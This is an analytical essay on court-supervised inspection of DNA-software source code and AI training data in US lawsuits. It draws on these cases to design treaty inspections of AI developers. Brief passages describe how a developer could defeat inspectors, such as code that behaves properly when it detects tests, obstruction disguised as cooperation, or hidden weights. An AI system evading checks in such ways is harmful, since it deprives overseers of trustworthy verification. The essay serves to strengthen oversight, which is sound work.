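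The Appellate Division used Perlin's estimate against the prosecution, reasoning that if understanding the code by eye took more than eight years, the limited access on offer couldn't be adequate. The judges said that an order limiting a reviewer of 170,000 lines to handwritten notes would bar meaningful inspection. They also pointed out that the Northern California model imposes no financial liability, although the court there handles some of the most valuable patent cases in the world. Nobody had shown them a case with terms as rigid as the company's.

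The judges ordered the trial court to make the prosecution produce the code and related documents under a protective order. A defendant in a similar case would have to show a particular need, and the trial judge would consider whether the request had a rational basis, how specific it was, how the court could protect the company's secrets, and anything unusual about the case. Pickett had met this test, largely through Adams's detailed statement.

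They were unimpressed by the 36 validation studies, in which laboratories had tried TrueAllele on DNA samples. Only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin was an author of six of those and had advised on the seventh. None had checked whether the code carried out the published method correctly. The program was also hard to check from its answers alone, because a likelihood ratio has no true value to compare it with, whereas a breath test can be compared with a blood test.

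### Reading the code or testing the program

The judges relied heavily on what had happened to two similar programs. New York City's medical examiner had used one, the Forensic Statistical Tool, in thousands of prosecutions. After a federal judge forced the city to produce the code, Adams found that the program sometimes dropped part of the DNA data from its calculation without notifying the user. This step didn't appear in the laboratory's published descriptions. The city later stopped using the program.

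The other program was STRmix, TrueAllele's main competitor. The judges wrote that analysts had discovered errors after STRmix's makers had to reveal the code. STRmix (2021) denied this two weeks later, and Schwartz repeated the denial for New Jersey's attorney general in *Brief and Appendix on Behalf of the Attorney General Amicus Curiae*. Outsiders had inspected STRmix's code three times and found no error that affected its performance, although some errors were present at the time. The makers knew of fourteen errors. They had found three by investigating odd results and eleven by calculating intermediate steps separately and comparing the numbers.

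STRmix's makers had an interest in this account, and Adams maintained that the code had revealed potential problems. But if the account is right, three supervised inspections missed real errors. The judges accepted that testing had caught the STRmix errors first. I suspect that reading code is better than testing at exposing a step that the documents leave out, but worse at catching a wrong number. Two programs are weak evidence for that, but an AI inspector would care a good deal about undocumented steps.

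According to Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele Source Code*, the trial court in Pickett's case issued its protective order on March 1, 2021. The opening of the Superior Court of New Jersey's *Protective Order for Litigation Involving Trade Secrets* closely follows the Northern California model, including the rule that the material may be used only for the lawsuit. Three days after the trial court's order, the state's Supreme Court put the appeal ruling on hold while prosecutors asked it to take the case.

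A federal judge in Pittsburgh had already followed the New Jersey reasoning. On February 26, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania (2021) ordered production of the TrueAllele code in the case of a man named Ellis, again under a protective order. The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) reported that defense teams had failed in 20 earlier attempts to obtain the code. But in at least one earlier case, a Virginia court had ordered production in 2019, and the Circuit Court of Fairfax County's *Protective Order* (2020) revised the terms at Cybergenetics' request.

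Most courts have ruled the other way. Cybergenetics' *Appellate Decisions* (2026) reports more than fifty rulings that admitted TrueAllele evidence and nine appellate decisions that upheld its reliability. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania and New Jersey, issued the latest of the nine in March 2026. In *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, Bove (2026) wrote that prosecutors didn't have to provide the source code to show that the program was reliable, and refused to authorize a "fishing expedition" through the code.

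Anderson's lawyers had other ways to examine the program. They had its algorithm and a log of changes to the code, and could run TrueAllele with the DNA profiles from the case and about 27,000 others. Their experts had seen the source code in another case. One expert cited an industry average of six errors per thousand lines, which would mean about a thousand errors in TrueAllele. Judge Bove objected that the lawyers hadn't connected this average to the program. An inspector who leaves a review room with only a general suspicion would probably meet the same objection.

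The company had also run five other programs on the DNA from the gun, and Bove described their results as similar to TrueAllele's ratio of 11.5 trillion. *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, a Forensic Magazine article written from the company's side, reports that all five connected Anderson to the gun, but the lowest ratio was 1,710 and the highest was 17.2 trillion. The article explains that the two most powerful programs gave the figures in the trillions. The comparison supports the claim that Anderson's DNA was on the gun, but gives much weaker support for TrueAllele's specific ratio.

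The same article questions spending ten years reading source code when the software could simply be tested. That objection is reasonable if the program's makers are honest. But two computer scientists who advised the New Jersey judges, Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, warned that correct answers on the samples tested don't guarantee correct answers on others. A dishonest developer could also defeat an inspector's tests by writing code that behaves properly whenever it detects one.

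Neither dispute involved cheating of that kind. The experts were looking for mistakes in code that the companies actually used, not for a program built to deceive them. The cases also give little reassurance about leaks, because a company might never find out that a reviewer later used an idea from its code.

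## OpenAI's inspection room for training data

AI developers encountered review rooms in copyright suits. Authors including Paul Tremblay, Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates sued OpenAI, alleging that it had trained its models on their books without permission. OpenAI denied the claims and argued that any copying was fair use, which US copyright law allows. To prove copying, the authors had to find their books in the training data, which OpenAI treated as proprietary.

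### The authors' terms

In September 2024, the two sides in Tremblay v. OpenAI agreed on how the plaintiff authors' team could inspect OpenAI's training data. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that a federal magistrate judge in California adopted the terms. According to Futurism, OpenAI had never before let outsiders view its training data. In *Discovery of Training Data in AI Litigation* (2025), Rao and Crudo, lawyers writing mainly for companies that face such suits, count the protocol among the first written specifically for training data and note that litigants in other cases have borrowed it.

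Most of the room's rules would be familiar to a patent lawyer. The authors' representatives could read the data only in a secured room at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, on a computer with no internet or shared network. They had to show identification, sign a visitors' log and a confidentiality agreement, qualify to see material at the protective order's highest level of secrecy, and leave their electronic devices outside. They could take notes and request printouts, but they couldn't copy the data.

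The protocol also required OpenAI to supply a README file that lists the data and explains its layout and how to search it. Reviewers need this guide because training data has no links like those in source code, where they can often work out where to go next by following how one part of a program calls another.

### The newspapers' version

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and the Daily News and several sister papers brought a similar suit. In October 2024 the newspapers accepted terms much like the authors', which the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York approved in its *Stipulation and Order Re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2024). The order's seven pages of rules show where the patent model had to change.

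The laptop in the room was networked to a host computer that held the training data, but not to any unauthorized machine. The room was open from 8:30 to 5:00 on business days, but if given notice, OpenAI had to make a reasonable effort to keep the data available to programs around the clock. A reviewer could therefore start a search in the afternoon and let it run overnight.

Reviewers could ask for extra software if they had a license for it and delivered it seven days ahead. Each program needed OpenAI's approval, which OpenAI couldn't unreasonably withhold. To get a printout, a reviewer saved the passage in a special folder with its file name and location. OpenAI then had seven business days to hand over the printout or object, and the judge would settle any dispute the two sides couldn't resolve themselves.

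The rules on notes would suit a treaty inspector fairly well. Reviewers typed their notes on a separate computer and took them away on a storage device at the end of each day, under supervision. They couldn't copy any training data, but they could record numbers of hits, file sizes and match scores. An inspector checking how much data went into a training run needs such totals far more than the text itself.

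OpenAI could watch the reviewers only from outside the room, and only to catch copying. This protected reviewers less than it seems to, because they ran their searches on a machine that OpenAI had built and maintained, and the order doesn't mention the machine's own records of those searches. The order also doesn't give reviewers a checksum for each file, as Delaware's default rules for source code do. OpenAI could add data later, and without checksums a returning reviewer would have no simple way to confirm that the older files were unchanged.

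Other developers accepted similar rooms. In the suit that the author Andrea Bartz and others brought against Anthropic, the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order Re Inspection Data Protocol* (2025) also called for a secure room, an offline computer and a directory of the data. Microsoft agreed to almost the same rules as OpenAI in a *Stipulation and Order* of March 2025 from the New York court. Microsoft's room covered only post-training data, the material used to refine a model after its main training. The company maintained that it had taken no part in the other stages, and the publishers kept the right to dispute that.

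### Twenty-seven days in the sandbox

The publishers called the New York arrangement "the sandbox", a term they credited to Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling evidence disputes. They started work within days of the order. By November 1, the two sides had sent Wang a joint letter in which they gave opposite accounts of the first three weeks (News Plaintiffs and OpenAI, 2024).

The publishers reported that they lost many hours of access to nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They alleged that OpenAI had refused to install some of their software, installed other programs late or incorrectly, and shut down searches that were running. Their lawyers and experts had spent 27 person-days in the sandbox. They had found millions of the publishers' works in the data and did not know how many more there were. The publishers wanted the judge to make OpenAI identify which of their works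 it had used for each family of models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4o.

OpenAI answered that "There is no 'sandbox.'" It said it had several hundred terabytes of text, far too much to hand over, so it had built a powerful virtual machine (a computer simulated in software on larger hardware) for searching it. OpenAI said it had also installed hundreds of tools at the publishers' request, and that other plaintiffs had used the system smoothly. Its investigation suggested that the publishers' consultants had overwhelmed the system with badly formed searches. OpenAI said the disruptions stopped after the consultants learned to manage the load.

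OpenAI complained in turn that the publishers hadn't scheduled their first visit until October, though the data had been available since June. It said they had asked for hundreds of irrelevant programs, including software for maps and audio and some that didn't exist. OpenAI had offered to run some of the searches itself but said the publishers hadn't sent the information it needed. It also objected that they were demanding separate answers about nearly 20 million works, which came to almost 500 million questions.

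Neither side denied that the system had failed, and both explanations are plausible. Hundreds of terabytes will strain most file systems, and a newcomer can easily write a search that ties one up. But an inspector from a rival state would have trouble telling an overloaded machine from deliberate obstruction, even if the developer was honest and tried to prove it hadn't interfered.

### The erased drive

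eDiscovery Today (2024) reported that OpenAI had provided two virtual machines for the searches, and that the publishers' lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours on them since November 1. According to the publishers' letter to the judge, OpenAI's engineers erased all the publishers' programs and search results from one of the machines on November 14.

The publishers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate, MediaPost reported. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but without the folder structure and file names. That loss is serious because a match is much weaker evidence if nobody can tell which dataset it came from.

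OpenAI denied deleting any evidence. Its lawyers wrote on November 22 that a configuration change requested by the publishers had removed the folder structure and some file names from one drive. Their letter, quoted in SENSI's *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit*, said the drive "was supposed to be used as a temporary cache". OpenAI maintains in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that the publishers were using the drive incorrectly, that no actual data was lost and that they only had to run their searches again.

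The training data itself seems to have survived, so "destroyed evidence" would overstate what happened, but the searches took so long that "run them again" is not an adequate answer either. The two sides agree that the folders disappeared after OpenAI's engineers made a change. A neutral administrator who recorded every request and change, like the one in the federal Toyota suits, could probably have told the judge within a day who had asked for what.

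### Six hours for one work

The authors in California cancelled a search of one of OpenAI's datasets for a single copyrighted work because it was going to take more than six hours, according to a January 2025 filing that Rao and Crudo cite. At six hours each, searching for a thousand works one after another would take about eight months of continuous running. Better software could search for many works at once, but the reviewers would need OpenAI's approval to install it.

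According to Rao and Crudo, Meta's Llama 3 model learned from 15 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes, while the Facebook app, a very large program, had about 100 million lines of code. The code reviewers in the Toyota and TrueAllele disputes could at least hope to read the parts that mattered, but nobody can read a meaningful share of a modern training set, so the inspection depends entirely on search tools.

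On January 27, 2025, the California court ordered OpenAI to give the authors' lawyers a complete copy of English Colang, a dataset used to train GPT-4, instead of limiting them to the review room. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes both sides' arguments. OpenAI had offered only the documents of 20,000 words or more, and warned that handing over everything would be burdensome and would put the data on a less secure system. The authors replied that the subset would miss some of the copying and that the full set would make the process more efficient.

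The judge took the security concern seriously and ordered the two sides to write a new security plan, which they filed under seal. So the authors got a copy of material that the original protocol had forbidden them to copy. A developer has a selfish reason to make its review room work well, because a judge who finds inspection too slow may order a copy instead. A treaty body might be tempted to do the same, and for model weights a copy would be the worst possible outcome.

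The court also let OpenAI keep the dataset's size and technical specifications secret. This does little harm to the other side in a copyright suit, since its lawyers can still see the figures. Under a treaty, however, the amount of data might be one of the main things a developer declares, so an inspector would need permission to report at least whether the declared figure matches the true one.

### Making the search smaller

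Some developers and courts have tried to reduce what a reviewer has to look through. Rao and Crudo suggest that the developer build an index of hash values, which work like checksums, with one for every work in the training data. The plaintiff would compute the hash of its own book or article and look for it in the index. A match would almost certainly mean the work was in the data, and the plaintiff wouldn't have to read anything else.

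Rao and Crudo suggest this but don't report a case that used it. It is weak for copyright because only an exact copy will match. If a developer had stripped out headlines or advertisements before training, its index would produce no matches. The developer also makes the index, so the plaintiff must trust that it is complete. A treaty inspector could reduce that problem by picking files at random from the real data and checking that their hashes appear in the index, though this wouldn't expose a dataset the developer had hidden.

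When record companies sued Udio, which makes AI-generated music, Udio let them analyze its training files with Audible Magic, a program that identifies recordings. Such a program can identify altered copies better than a hash can. Using an established outside product also makes sense because both sides can learn how well it works without relying on the company under inspection.

In Kadrey v. Meta, Meta persuaded the court to limit which data the plaintiffs could inspect. The plaintiffs, a group of authors, wanted the raw data behind the company's Llama models. The judge agreed that they were entitled to learn whether their works were in the datasets used for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. But he limited the inspection to processed data because the raw data was far larger. Meta's records of its training work helped convince him that the authors didn't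 need all of the raw data.

This limit might be acceptable for a treaty inspector. Repeating a stretch of a training run requires the data that the model actually received, and the raw files would mostly be a distraction. The raw files would matter if the treaty regulated where data came from or how the developer filtered it, because an inspector who saw only the processed version would have to trust the developer's account of every earlier step.

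Inspection can work when reviewers find what they need. Rao and Crudo cite Thomson Reuters v. Ross, in which a court in Delaware could see copied material in the defendant's training data and ruled, without a trial on that point, that the defendant had infringed.

### Paying to question the model

The publishers also wanted to examine the finished models. A language model can memorize passages from its training data and repeat them, which lawyers in these cases call regurgitation. An expert can test for this by typing the opening of an article and checking whether the model reproduces the rest. The test gives the expert some evidence of what the model contains without requiring access to a copy of its weights.

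The two sides disagreed over the cost of the inspection. OpenAI proposed a cap of $15,000 worth of queries through its programming interface, with the publishers paying retail prices for more, according to Best of AI's *OpenAI accused of trying to profit off AI model inspection in court* (2024), which summarizes an Ars Technica report. The Times said it needed about $800,000 worth, so the cap would have covered less than 2 percent of its plan. Retail prices include any profit, so neither figure measures what the inspection would have cost OpenAI.

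The court directed OpenAI to provide one week of free searches, and the publishers told the judge the following March that they had carried out their inspection on those terms (News Plaintiffs, 2025). A week is a tight limit. How much an expert can learn in that time depends heavily on how many queries the system accepts per minute, so an inspection agreement should specify that number.

The week did not cover every model. Microsoft refused to open Deucalion, a version of one of OpenAI's GPT models that it had fine-tuned for its Copilot chatbot, because users had only had access to it through other layers of software. Microsoft also resisted questions about the version of Copilot launched in October 2024, arguing that its new software architecture made it a different product. The publishers answered that both versions used OpenAI's models and repeated their articles. If a treaty listed models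 by name, developers and inspectors could argue after every release about whether the new model was covered.

### The 2026 sanctions motion

On July 9, 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. Their brief (News Plaintiffs, 2026) alleges that for two years OpenAI hid that it could search its training data and chat logs for their work, and that it had already run such searches before the first newspaper sued.

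The accusation goes back to the September 2024 hearing that led to the sandbox. OpenAI's lawyers told Judge Wang that it had no tools to search the training datasets efficiently, and that a search would take OpenAI a very long time too. Wang wondered aloud why it would be more practical for the plaintiffs to search, but approved the arrangement. In March 2025 the lawyers wrote that OpenAI had no tool that could search for the publishers' intellectual property.

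The publishers contrast those statements with an internal effort called Project Giraffe. They say it began in May 2022, before ChatGPT launched, and dealt with regurgitation. They allege that OpenAI built tools to search the training data for their content, and other tools to strip personal details from chats. By June 2023, they allege, it had collected 78 million cleaned conversations. They also allege that OpenAI ran tests on this material and built a filter to stop its models from repeating protected text.

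Their main evidence is the sworn testimony of Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee who spoke for the company. Wang had found him badly underprepared at his first session in January 2026 and ordered another three and a half hours of questions, according to a press report reposted by Currier. The second session took place in April. Outsiders can't judge what he admitted because the public version of the testimony is largely blacked out, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted. Many of the passages in the brief that describe the alleged searches are also blacked out.

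Much of the motion concerns chat logs, which show whether ChatGPT repeated articles to its users. The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations but accepted a sample of 20 million. They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations, some of them after Wang ordered it in May 2025 to preserve them. They also allege that OpenAI replaced about a tenth of the sample with other chats. OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 with 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool. Wang called it "unusable", and OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions in January, a week before the deadline for gathering facts.

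OpenAI fought against producing the collection of 78 million chats, and in March 2026 Wang ordered the company to hand over 88 million logs from before it introduced its filter, Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported. In May, according to the publishers, OpenAI told them that the 78 million chats had been on the training-data machine since April 2025. The publishers believe OpenAI had either lost track of its own files or buried them. Either way, their reviewers had been working on the same machine as the data they wanted without recognizing it, which shows how much an inspection depends on the README file.

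The publishers want Wang to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats, to treat it as established that ChatGPT's logs show substantial copying, and to tell the jury so. They also want OpenAI to pay their legal and expert costs, including those for time spent in the sandbox.

### OpenAI's reply

An OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" and accused the Times of trying to invade the privacy of people with no connection to the case, according to Associated Press' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). In its formal answer in mid-August, the company accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and of seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). OpenAI said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on one of the largest productions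 of evidence in American litigation. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI also argued the publishers had mischaracterized events and were attacking routine practices in a hard-fought case.

OpenAI's earlier statements, some of which the publishers quote against it, suggest how it might defend the details. In February 2025 it told the publishers that the Giraffe tool they had identified didn't work in a way that matched their request. A year later it told the court that the Giraffe analysis addressed a different but closely related question. OpenAI (2025) argued in November that no earlier order had settled how to sample the chats, or whether it had to hand over a whole sample rather than only the relevant chats. It also had a real privacy interest to protect, since the people in those chats weren't part of the lawsuit.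 Judge Sidney Stein, who oversees the case, nevertheless upheld the order to produce the chats.

Both sides could be partly right. A tool that finds passages a model is likely to repeat could turn up many Times articles and still fail to produce a complete list of 20 million works. OpenAI's September 2024 statement was about searching "efficiently", so it could be true even if a slow search was possible. In March 2025 OpenAI denied having any tool for the job, which is harder to defend if Monaco testified as the publishers allege.

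Wang had put off earlier requests for sanctions in March and April. OpenAI's list of developments in the case runs to October 30, 2026, and includes no decision on the July motion, though OpenAI chooses what to include. The claim that OpenAI misled the court remains an allegation until a judge rules.

### When the inspected company runs the room

OpenAI had good reasons for building the room itself. Under Delaware's default arrangement for source code, a neutral agent can keep the code on a computer in an office. But several hundred terabytes of data require substantial hardware and people who understand how the files are organized, and in 2024 those people worked for OpenAI. Moving the data elsewhere would also have created a second copy that could be stolen. Moving an AI developer's weights would create the same risk.

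But running the room gave OpenAI much control over the inspection. OpenAI wrote the guide to the files, and its engineers decided how fast the machine was, approved the reviewers' software, repaired the system when it broke and could delete the reviewers' work by accident. This control can cause trouble even without bad faith, and a company acting in bad faith could use any part of it to slow an inspection down while appearing to cooperate.

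A treaty could leave the data where it is and have somebody other than the developer control access to it. This could be a neutral administrator, like the one in the Toyota suits, working inside the developer's building. The inspector's search results should be backed up and stored on a drive that the developer's engineers can't alter. If the machine fails, the inspector should get the lost time back, because three days of outages would cut a one-week visit to four days.

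The administrator couldn't fix the imbalance in knowledge. A developer's engineers know which searches they have run and which tools they have built, while an inspector has to guess. It would help to require the developer to list these searches and tools in a signed statement before the visit, with a penalty for omissions, because a general question like "Can you search this data?" is too easy to answer with a qualified no.

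The publishers eventually got answers, but they could keep going back to a judge. They count at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings on these disputes. In June 2024, OpenAI sent them a list of search terms that included the word "Giraffe". By their account, it took until April 2026 to get a witness who would explain what Giraffe was.

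## Who is allowed in, and what they remember: three disputes

The newspapers and OpenAI fought mostly over a machine and the data on it. In other cases, companies have tried to keep particular experts away from their secrets, and have accused lawyers of using what they learned in one lawsuit to prepare another.

### Honest people who can't forget

US judges have a test for deciding whether someone is too close to one company to see a competitor's secrets. It comes from U.S. Steel v. United States, a 1984 Federal Circuit decision. A lower court had barred U.S. Steel's in-house lawyers from seeing confidential information in a trade case simply because the company employed them. The Federal Circuit rejected that blanket rule and told judges to look at what each lawyer does.

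Access depends on whether the lawyer takes part in competitive decision-making, which the court defined as advising on choices like prices or product design in light of similar information about a competitor. A staff lawyer who only handles lawsuits might qualify, but a lawyer who also helps set prices would not. An outside lawyer who gives the client that kind of advice could also be excluded.

The Federal Circuit applied the idea to patent work in In re Deutsche Bank (2010), which concerned when a lawyer should be exempt from a prosecution bar. The judges repeated an observation from a 1980 case that people find it very hard to set aside something they have learned, however good their intentions. A promise not to misuse a secret doesn't help much when a lawyer uses the secret without realizing where the idea came from.

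Under Deutsche Bank, a company that wants a bar must show that its length, its scope and the information that triggers it fit the risk. Technical information about an unreleased product is more likely to justify a bar than ordinary financial data. A lawyer who wants an exemption must show that their patent work is unlikely to involve competitive decision-making on the same subject, and that losing them would harm the client more than accidental use of the information would harm the other side. A lawyer who only files paperwork with the patent office has a much better chance of an exemption than one who writes the claims.

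The same test would work reasonably well for treaty inspectors, since it depends on a person's job rather than their employer. An official who advises a government on which AI models to build next would fail, while a colleague in the same government who audits electricity records might pass.

### Ben Zhao and the image generators

In Andersen v. Stability AI, a group of artists accused Stability AI, Midjourney and other companies of misusing their work to train AI image generators. The artists wanted Ben Zhao, a computer science professor at the University of Chicago, as an expert witness. The companies objected to showing him their source code, training data and other highly confidential material. Because Zhao is a professor, it wasn't obvious that a test about competitors applied to him.

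Zhao leads a project that builds software to protect artists from such models. One program, Glaze, makes subtle changes to a digital picture so that a model can't accurately imitate the artist's style. Another, Nightshade, alters pictures so that a model trained on enough of them makes mistakes, such as drawing a leather purse when someone asks for a cow.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Defendants' Request Regarding Disclosure to Dr. Zhao* (2025) sets out both sides' arguments. The artists pointed out that Zhao relied on research grants and wasn't competing for the companies' customers. They also said the secrets would be useless to his research, because neither the code nor the training data would show whether a company had bypassed his tools. The companies said he could use what he saw to harm their products more effectively.

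As in the California model order, the companies had to prove that the risk outweighed the need for this expert. Magistrate Judge Lisa Cisneros decided that they had. She considered Zhao to be in "functional competition" with them because his tools made their models less reliable and so affected their business. She believed him that Glaze and Nightshade were essentially finished, and did not suggest that he would deliberately misuse anything. But he hadn't agreed to stop developing similar tools during the lawsuit, and she found that the secrets might still blend with his other knowledge and surface in later work, despite his promise to use them only for the case.

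The artists' need for Zhao then had to be very strong. Cisneros required him to have unique knowledge of AI image generation, and accepted that few experts in the field were free of ties to a direct competitor. But the companies had pointed to academic papers with hundreds of authors between them, and Emily Wenger, a former student of Zhao's, was already an expert in a similar suit against Google. The artists themselves had called Zhao one of a few independent experts of his caliber, which implied there were others.

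The artists asked the district judge, William Orrick, to overturn the decision, which he could do only if it was clearly wrong or contrary to law. He refused in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Relief from Pretrial Order of Magistrate Judge* (2025). He acknowledged that none of the cases the two sides cited dealt with an academic like Zhao, and that the ruling might broaden who counts as a competitor. But he found the potential harm obvious even without sworn statements from the companies to support it. Zhao could still testify or otherwise help the artists as long as he didn't see the secrets, and Orrick was willing to consider giving them more time to find another expert.

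The companies gained a better argument during the dispute. Stability AI's *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Relief from Nondispositive Pretrial Order* (2025) quotes a June 2025 paper that Zhao co-wrote about a new tool called Hemlock. In it, Zhao and his co-writers complain that they couldn't get concrete information about the training data or image captions behind SDXL. SDXL is one of the Stability models whose training data the artists wanted Zhao to inspect, so the secrets would very likely have been useful to him.

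The artists also objected that restricting Zhao's research, even temporarily, would violate his right to free speech. The companies answered that the artists had already accepted a similar limit in the two-year ban on patent work. The comparison isn't perfect, because giving up one kind of legal work for two years is a much smaller sacrifice for a lawyer than giving up a main line of research is for a scientist.

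### What this would mean for safety researchers

AI developers could use the same reasoning to reject many safety researchers as inspectors. A company could argue that someone who publishes ways to get past a model's safeguards also makes the model less reliable, even if that person works at a university and has never sold anything.

The ruling doesn't go quite that far, because Zhao releases tools for artists to use against the companies' models. A researcher who reports a weakness privately so that the developer can fix it has a good argument for different treatment. Cisneros also gave weight to Zhao's failure to agree to stop. An inspector who paused research on attacking models during the inspection and for some time afterward might therefore be acceptable, though some of the best researchers would probably refuse to do so.

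Developers would find it harder to argue that other experts exist, because few people know how to train a frontier model. Many of those people work for a developer and could easily fail the older test in U.S. Steel. If a treaty applied both tests strictly, a developer could reject the industry's engineers as competitors and its critics as adversaries. The remaining candidates might lack the experience to notice a program that loads hidden weights instead of training a model.

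Orrick's ruling suggests a way to use people like Zhao anyway. A researcher who is good at breaking models could design the tests for an inspection without seeing any secrets, and an inspector with fewer conflicts could run them in the review room. This would be slower, because the two could discuss the results only in general terms, but it would be better than losing the researcher's help altogether.

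### The publishers and the song list

Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic for using song lyrics to train its Claude models. While that suit was under way, the separate Bartz case revealed that Anthropic had downloaded books from pirate libraries through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users usually upload pieces of a file while downloading it. Anthropic settled the piracy claims in Bartz for $1.5 billion.

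The publishers wanted to add similar claims to their own suit. In September 2025 they told the court that they would have to sue separately if Anthropic blocked this, according to Bloomberg Law's *Music Firms Threaten Anthropic With New Suit Including Piracy Claim* (2025). Judge Eumi Lee refused permission in October because the publishers hadn't investigated the piracy diligently enough. *No Bartz II* (2025), a post on the legal blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, predicted that the publishers would be unable to bring the claims later.

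The two sides then disagreed about a list of songs. The publishers had asked for the contents of a dataset that included lyrics. Anthropic offered the lyrics of the 500 or so works in the lawsuit, along with the titles and artists of all the other works in the dataset, but only if the publishers first promised not to use the list of other works outside the case. The publishers refused. A music publisher could use such a list to find other songs to sue over, or its law firm could use it to find other publishers to approach.

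Anthropic asked the court to confirm that the protective order banned using its confidential material to investigate or pursue future claims. It also wanted the publishers' lead lawyer, Matthew Oppenheim, to declare that nobody at his firm or at the publishers had used the material that way. The declaration would also have to cover confidential material from Bartz, which lawyers at the firm had seen. If Oppenheim couldn't make the declaration, Anthropic wanted the firm and its clients to destroy any work based on improper use, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic seeks clarification and order requiring Matthew Oppenheim to declare* (2025) reported.

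In *Order re Discovery Disputes; Setting Hearing* (2025), Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen decided only the narrower question, about the list, and gave Anthropic five business days to hand it over. She saw no need for a special promise because the protective order already limited the use of highly confidential material to "prosecuting, defending or attempting to settle this litigation". She also worried that requiring one would lead to similar demands over every disputed document in other cases. She postponed the broader question until both sides had finished their written arguments.

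### Total amnesia

The publishers relied mainly on Judge Kleinfeld's ruling in *In Re Dual-deck Video Cassette Recorder Antitrust Litigation* (1993). Go-Video, an Arizona company, had sued Matsushita and others in 1987 for violating competition law. The protective order allowed the parties to use information from discovery only in that lawsuit and not "for any other purpose whatsoever". Go-Video found what it considered evidence of further violations and asked to add them to its suit. The trial court refused, so in 1990 Go-Video filed a second suit.

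In the second case, Go-Video's lawyers referred to material from the first in the complaint, in a sealed request to stop the destruction of evidence, and in a request for documents. The trial court held the company in contempt. The appeals court reversed, although it agreed that each reference was a technical violation.

Kleinfeld reasoned that the order would be absurd if taken literally. Lawyers can't achieve "total amnesia", and everything Go-Video's lawyers did in the second case would draw on what they had learned in the first, so they could comply only by giving up competition law altogether. The judges therefore read the order in light of its purpose, which was to protect commercial secrets from disclosure, not to protect the defendants from being sued. Nobody had accused Go-Video of revealing any secrets.

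The publishers' case closely resembles Go-Video's, including the refused request to add claims. According to Anthropic's *Defendant's Reply in Support of Motion for Clarification of Protective Order* (2025), the publishers argued that they may use what they have learned to prepare another suit, provided that the new complaint doesn't "specifically disclose or rely on" confidential material. They also maintained that they had always complied with the order, that Anthropic hadn't identified an actual violation, and that Anthropic was trying to use the order to immunize itself against future claims. Because this is Anthropic's summary, it may make the publishers' position sound more extreme than it was.

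Anthropic argued that Dual-Deck concerned a much broader order. Go-Video could not reuse anything it had obtained in discovery, whereas the Northern California model restricts only material that a party has marked as confidential. Anthropic accepted that lawyers may rely on general knowledge from an earlier case, but objected to them deliberately searching confidential documents to build a new case.

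Other courts have set similar limits, judging by the rulings Anthropic quotes. In 2015, a federal court in Kansas told lawyers that they didn't have to forget what they had learned, but couldn't search everything the other side had produced for support for separate claims. In 2022, a Colorado court let a party use its knowledge that certain documents existed, but not rely on their confidential contents for a specific purpose.

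Both sides could point to bad incentives. Anthropic warned that if its opponents could reuse secrets, lawyers would ask for far more than a case needed, and companies would resist every request. That seems right, and a developer facing an inspector would behave the same way. But under Anthropic's reading, lawyers who came across evidence of a different wrong could do little about it. Anthropic answered that they could still sue using public information and general knowledge, but that isn't much help if the only evidence is confidential.

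Anthropic seems to have the better argument on the wording, since "only" for this litigation is hard to read as permission to prepare another lawsuit. It had much less evidence that anyone had broken the rule. Its strongest example was a request about Anthropic's use of LibGen, a pirate library, in the filters on its models. Anthropic said that no public filing in Bartz had mentioned this use, and that the publishers' lawyers had conceded relying on confidential information from that case to ask about it. The lawyers declared that their requests about torrenting came only from public Bartz filings, but Anthropic said this didn't explain the request about the filters.

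Anthropic also complained that the lawyers wouldn't say whether they had read confidential Bartz testimony to prepare for interviews with its staff. It wanted the judge to ask them directly. A company in this position usually can't tell where its opponents' questions came from.

The publishers filed their second lawsuit on January 28, 2026, seeking $3 billion, according to Law360's *Concord Music Group, Inc. et al v. Anthropic PBC*. They alleged that Anthropic had torrented 714 of their works and brought other copyright claims over another 20,517. They said in Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendant's Motion to Stay* (2026) that they had identified the torrented works from public information and couldn't know the full number without discovery.

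In March, Anthropic (2026) asked the court to pause the new suit, arguing that it largely repeated the old one. Anthropic didn't accuse the publishers in that motion of using confidential material to prepare the new suit, and neither side mentioned in its March filing an answer to the question van Keulen had put off. In April, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California paused most of the litigation for about 90 days but refused Anthropic's request for a longer stay of the new suit (*Order Regarding Temporary Stay of Related Actions*, 2026). A challenge to some of van Keulen's orders was still pending, but the court didn't explain in the April order what the challenge concerned.

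Treaty inspectors would soon face the same problem. Suppose an inspector checking one declared training run sees a log entry that refers to another run, which the developer never declared. If the inspector may use the information only to check the first run, the treaty body couldn't act on what may be the most important discovery of the visit. A better rule would let the treaty body use the information to check compliance with any part of the treaty, and forbid every commercial or military use.

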